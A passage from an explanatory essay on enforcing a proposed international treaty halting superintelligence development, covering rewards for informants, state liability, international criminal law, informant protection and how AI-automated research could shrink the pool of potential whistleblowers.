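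Scher and colleagues left rewards out of the text of their draft and warned that governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their own countries. Even friendly states object to such payments. Switzerland issued arrest warrants for three German tax inspectors in 2012, after German officials bought stolen data on Swiss bank accounts. A defender of rewards can reply that a state that has signed the treaty has itself made the conduct illegal, so the informant is helping to enforce that state's own law. This argument is fairly convincing for a tip about a rogue company, but less so for a government scientist who goes to a rival's intelligence service, because the scientist will probably know other military secrets too. Paying only for reports made to the treaty body, and only for facts about violations, would partly answer the objection.

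### When the state breaks its own law

Some national laws on chemical weapons apply to the state itself. Canada's implementing act binds the Crown, and Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* law rules out official capacity and superior orders as defences. These provisions help if the courts are independent or the government later changes, but they do little while the people giving the orders control the prosecutors. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* notes that Ukraine has reported over 10,000 Russian breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 2022. Russian courts will not try those cases while the war goes on.

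Making violations an international crime could avoid relying on national prosecutors. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence at the expense of the people of Earth. The International Criminal Court does not accept official rank or superior orders as a defence to crimes against humanity. But the United States and China do not belong to the court and could veto any Security Council referral. The proposed wording would be hard to apply, because most people who want to build superintelligence say it will benefit everyone. A crime of knowingly exceeding the treaty's limits would be easier to prove. Even without a trial, the risk of arrest abroad might deter some scientists from joining a state project.

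Scher also proposes that national leaders announce that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, and their answers filled about 700 pages. Officials will evidently report their own agency when its head asks them to, but a leader who had ordered a secret project would not make such a request.

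The halt treaty has a serious flaw for informants who act alone. The treaty body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the US and Chinese governments. It must also protect informants' identities, but if only thirty people know about a hidden site, a detailed report about it could identify its author. Mistreating an informant violates the treaty, but the council decides how to respond to violations, and the accused government could block any action. A careful Chinese or American informant would therefore leave the country first, with any family, and report directly to the other government. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, had already left Israel when he revealed its nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, but Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

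A state can also reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. If AI systems did most of the research, the project might need 20 employees instead of 200. With the same 1% chance that each employee reports it in a given year, the chance that nobody reports it that year would rise from 13% to 82%.
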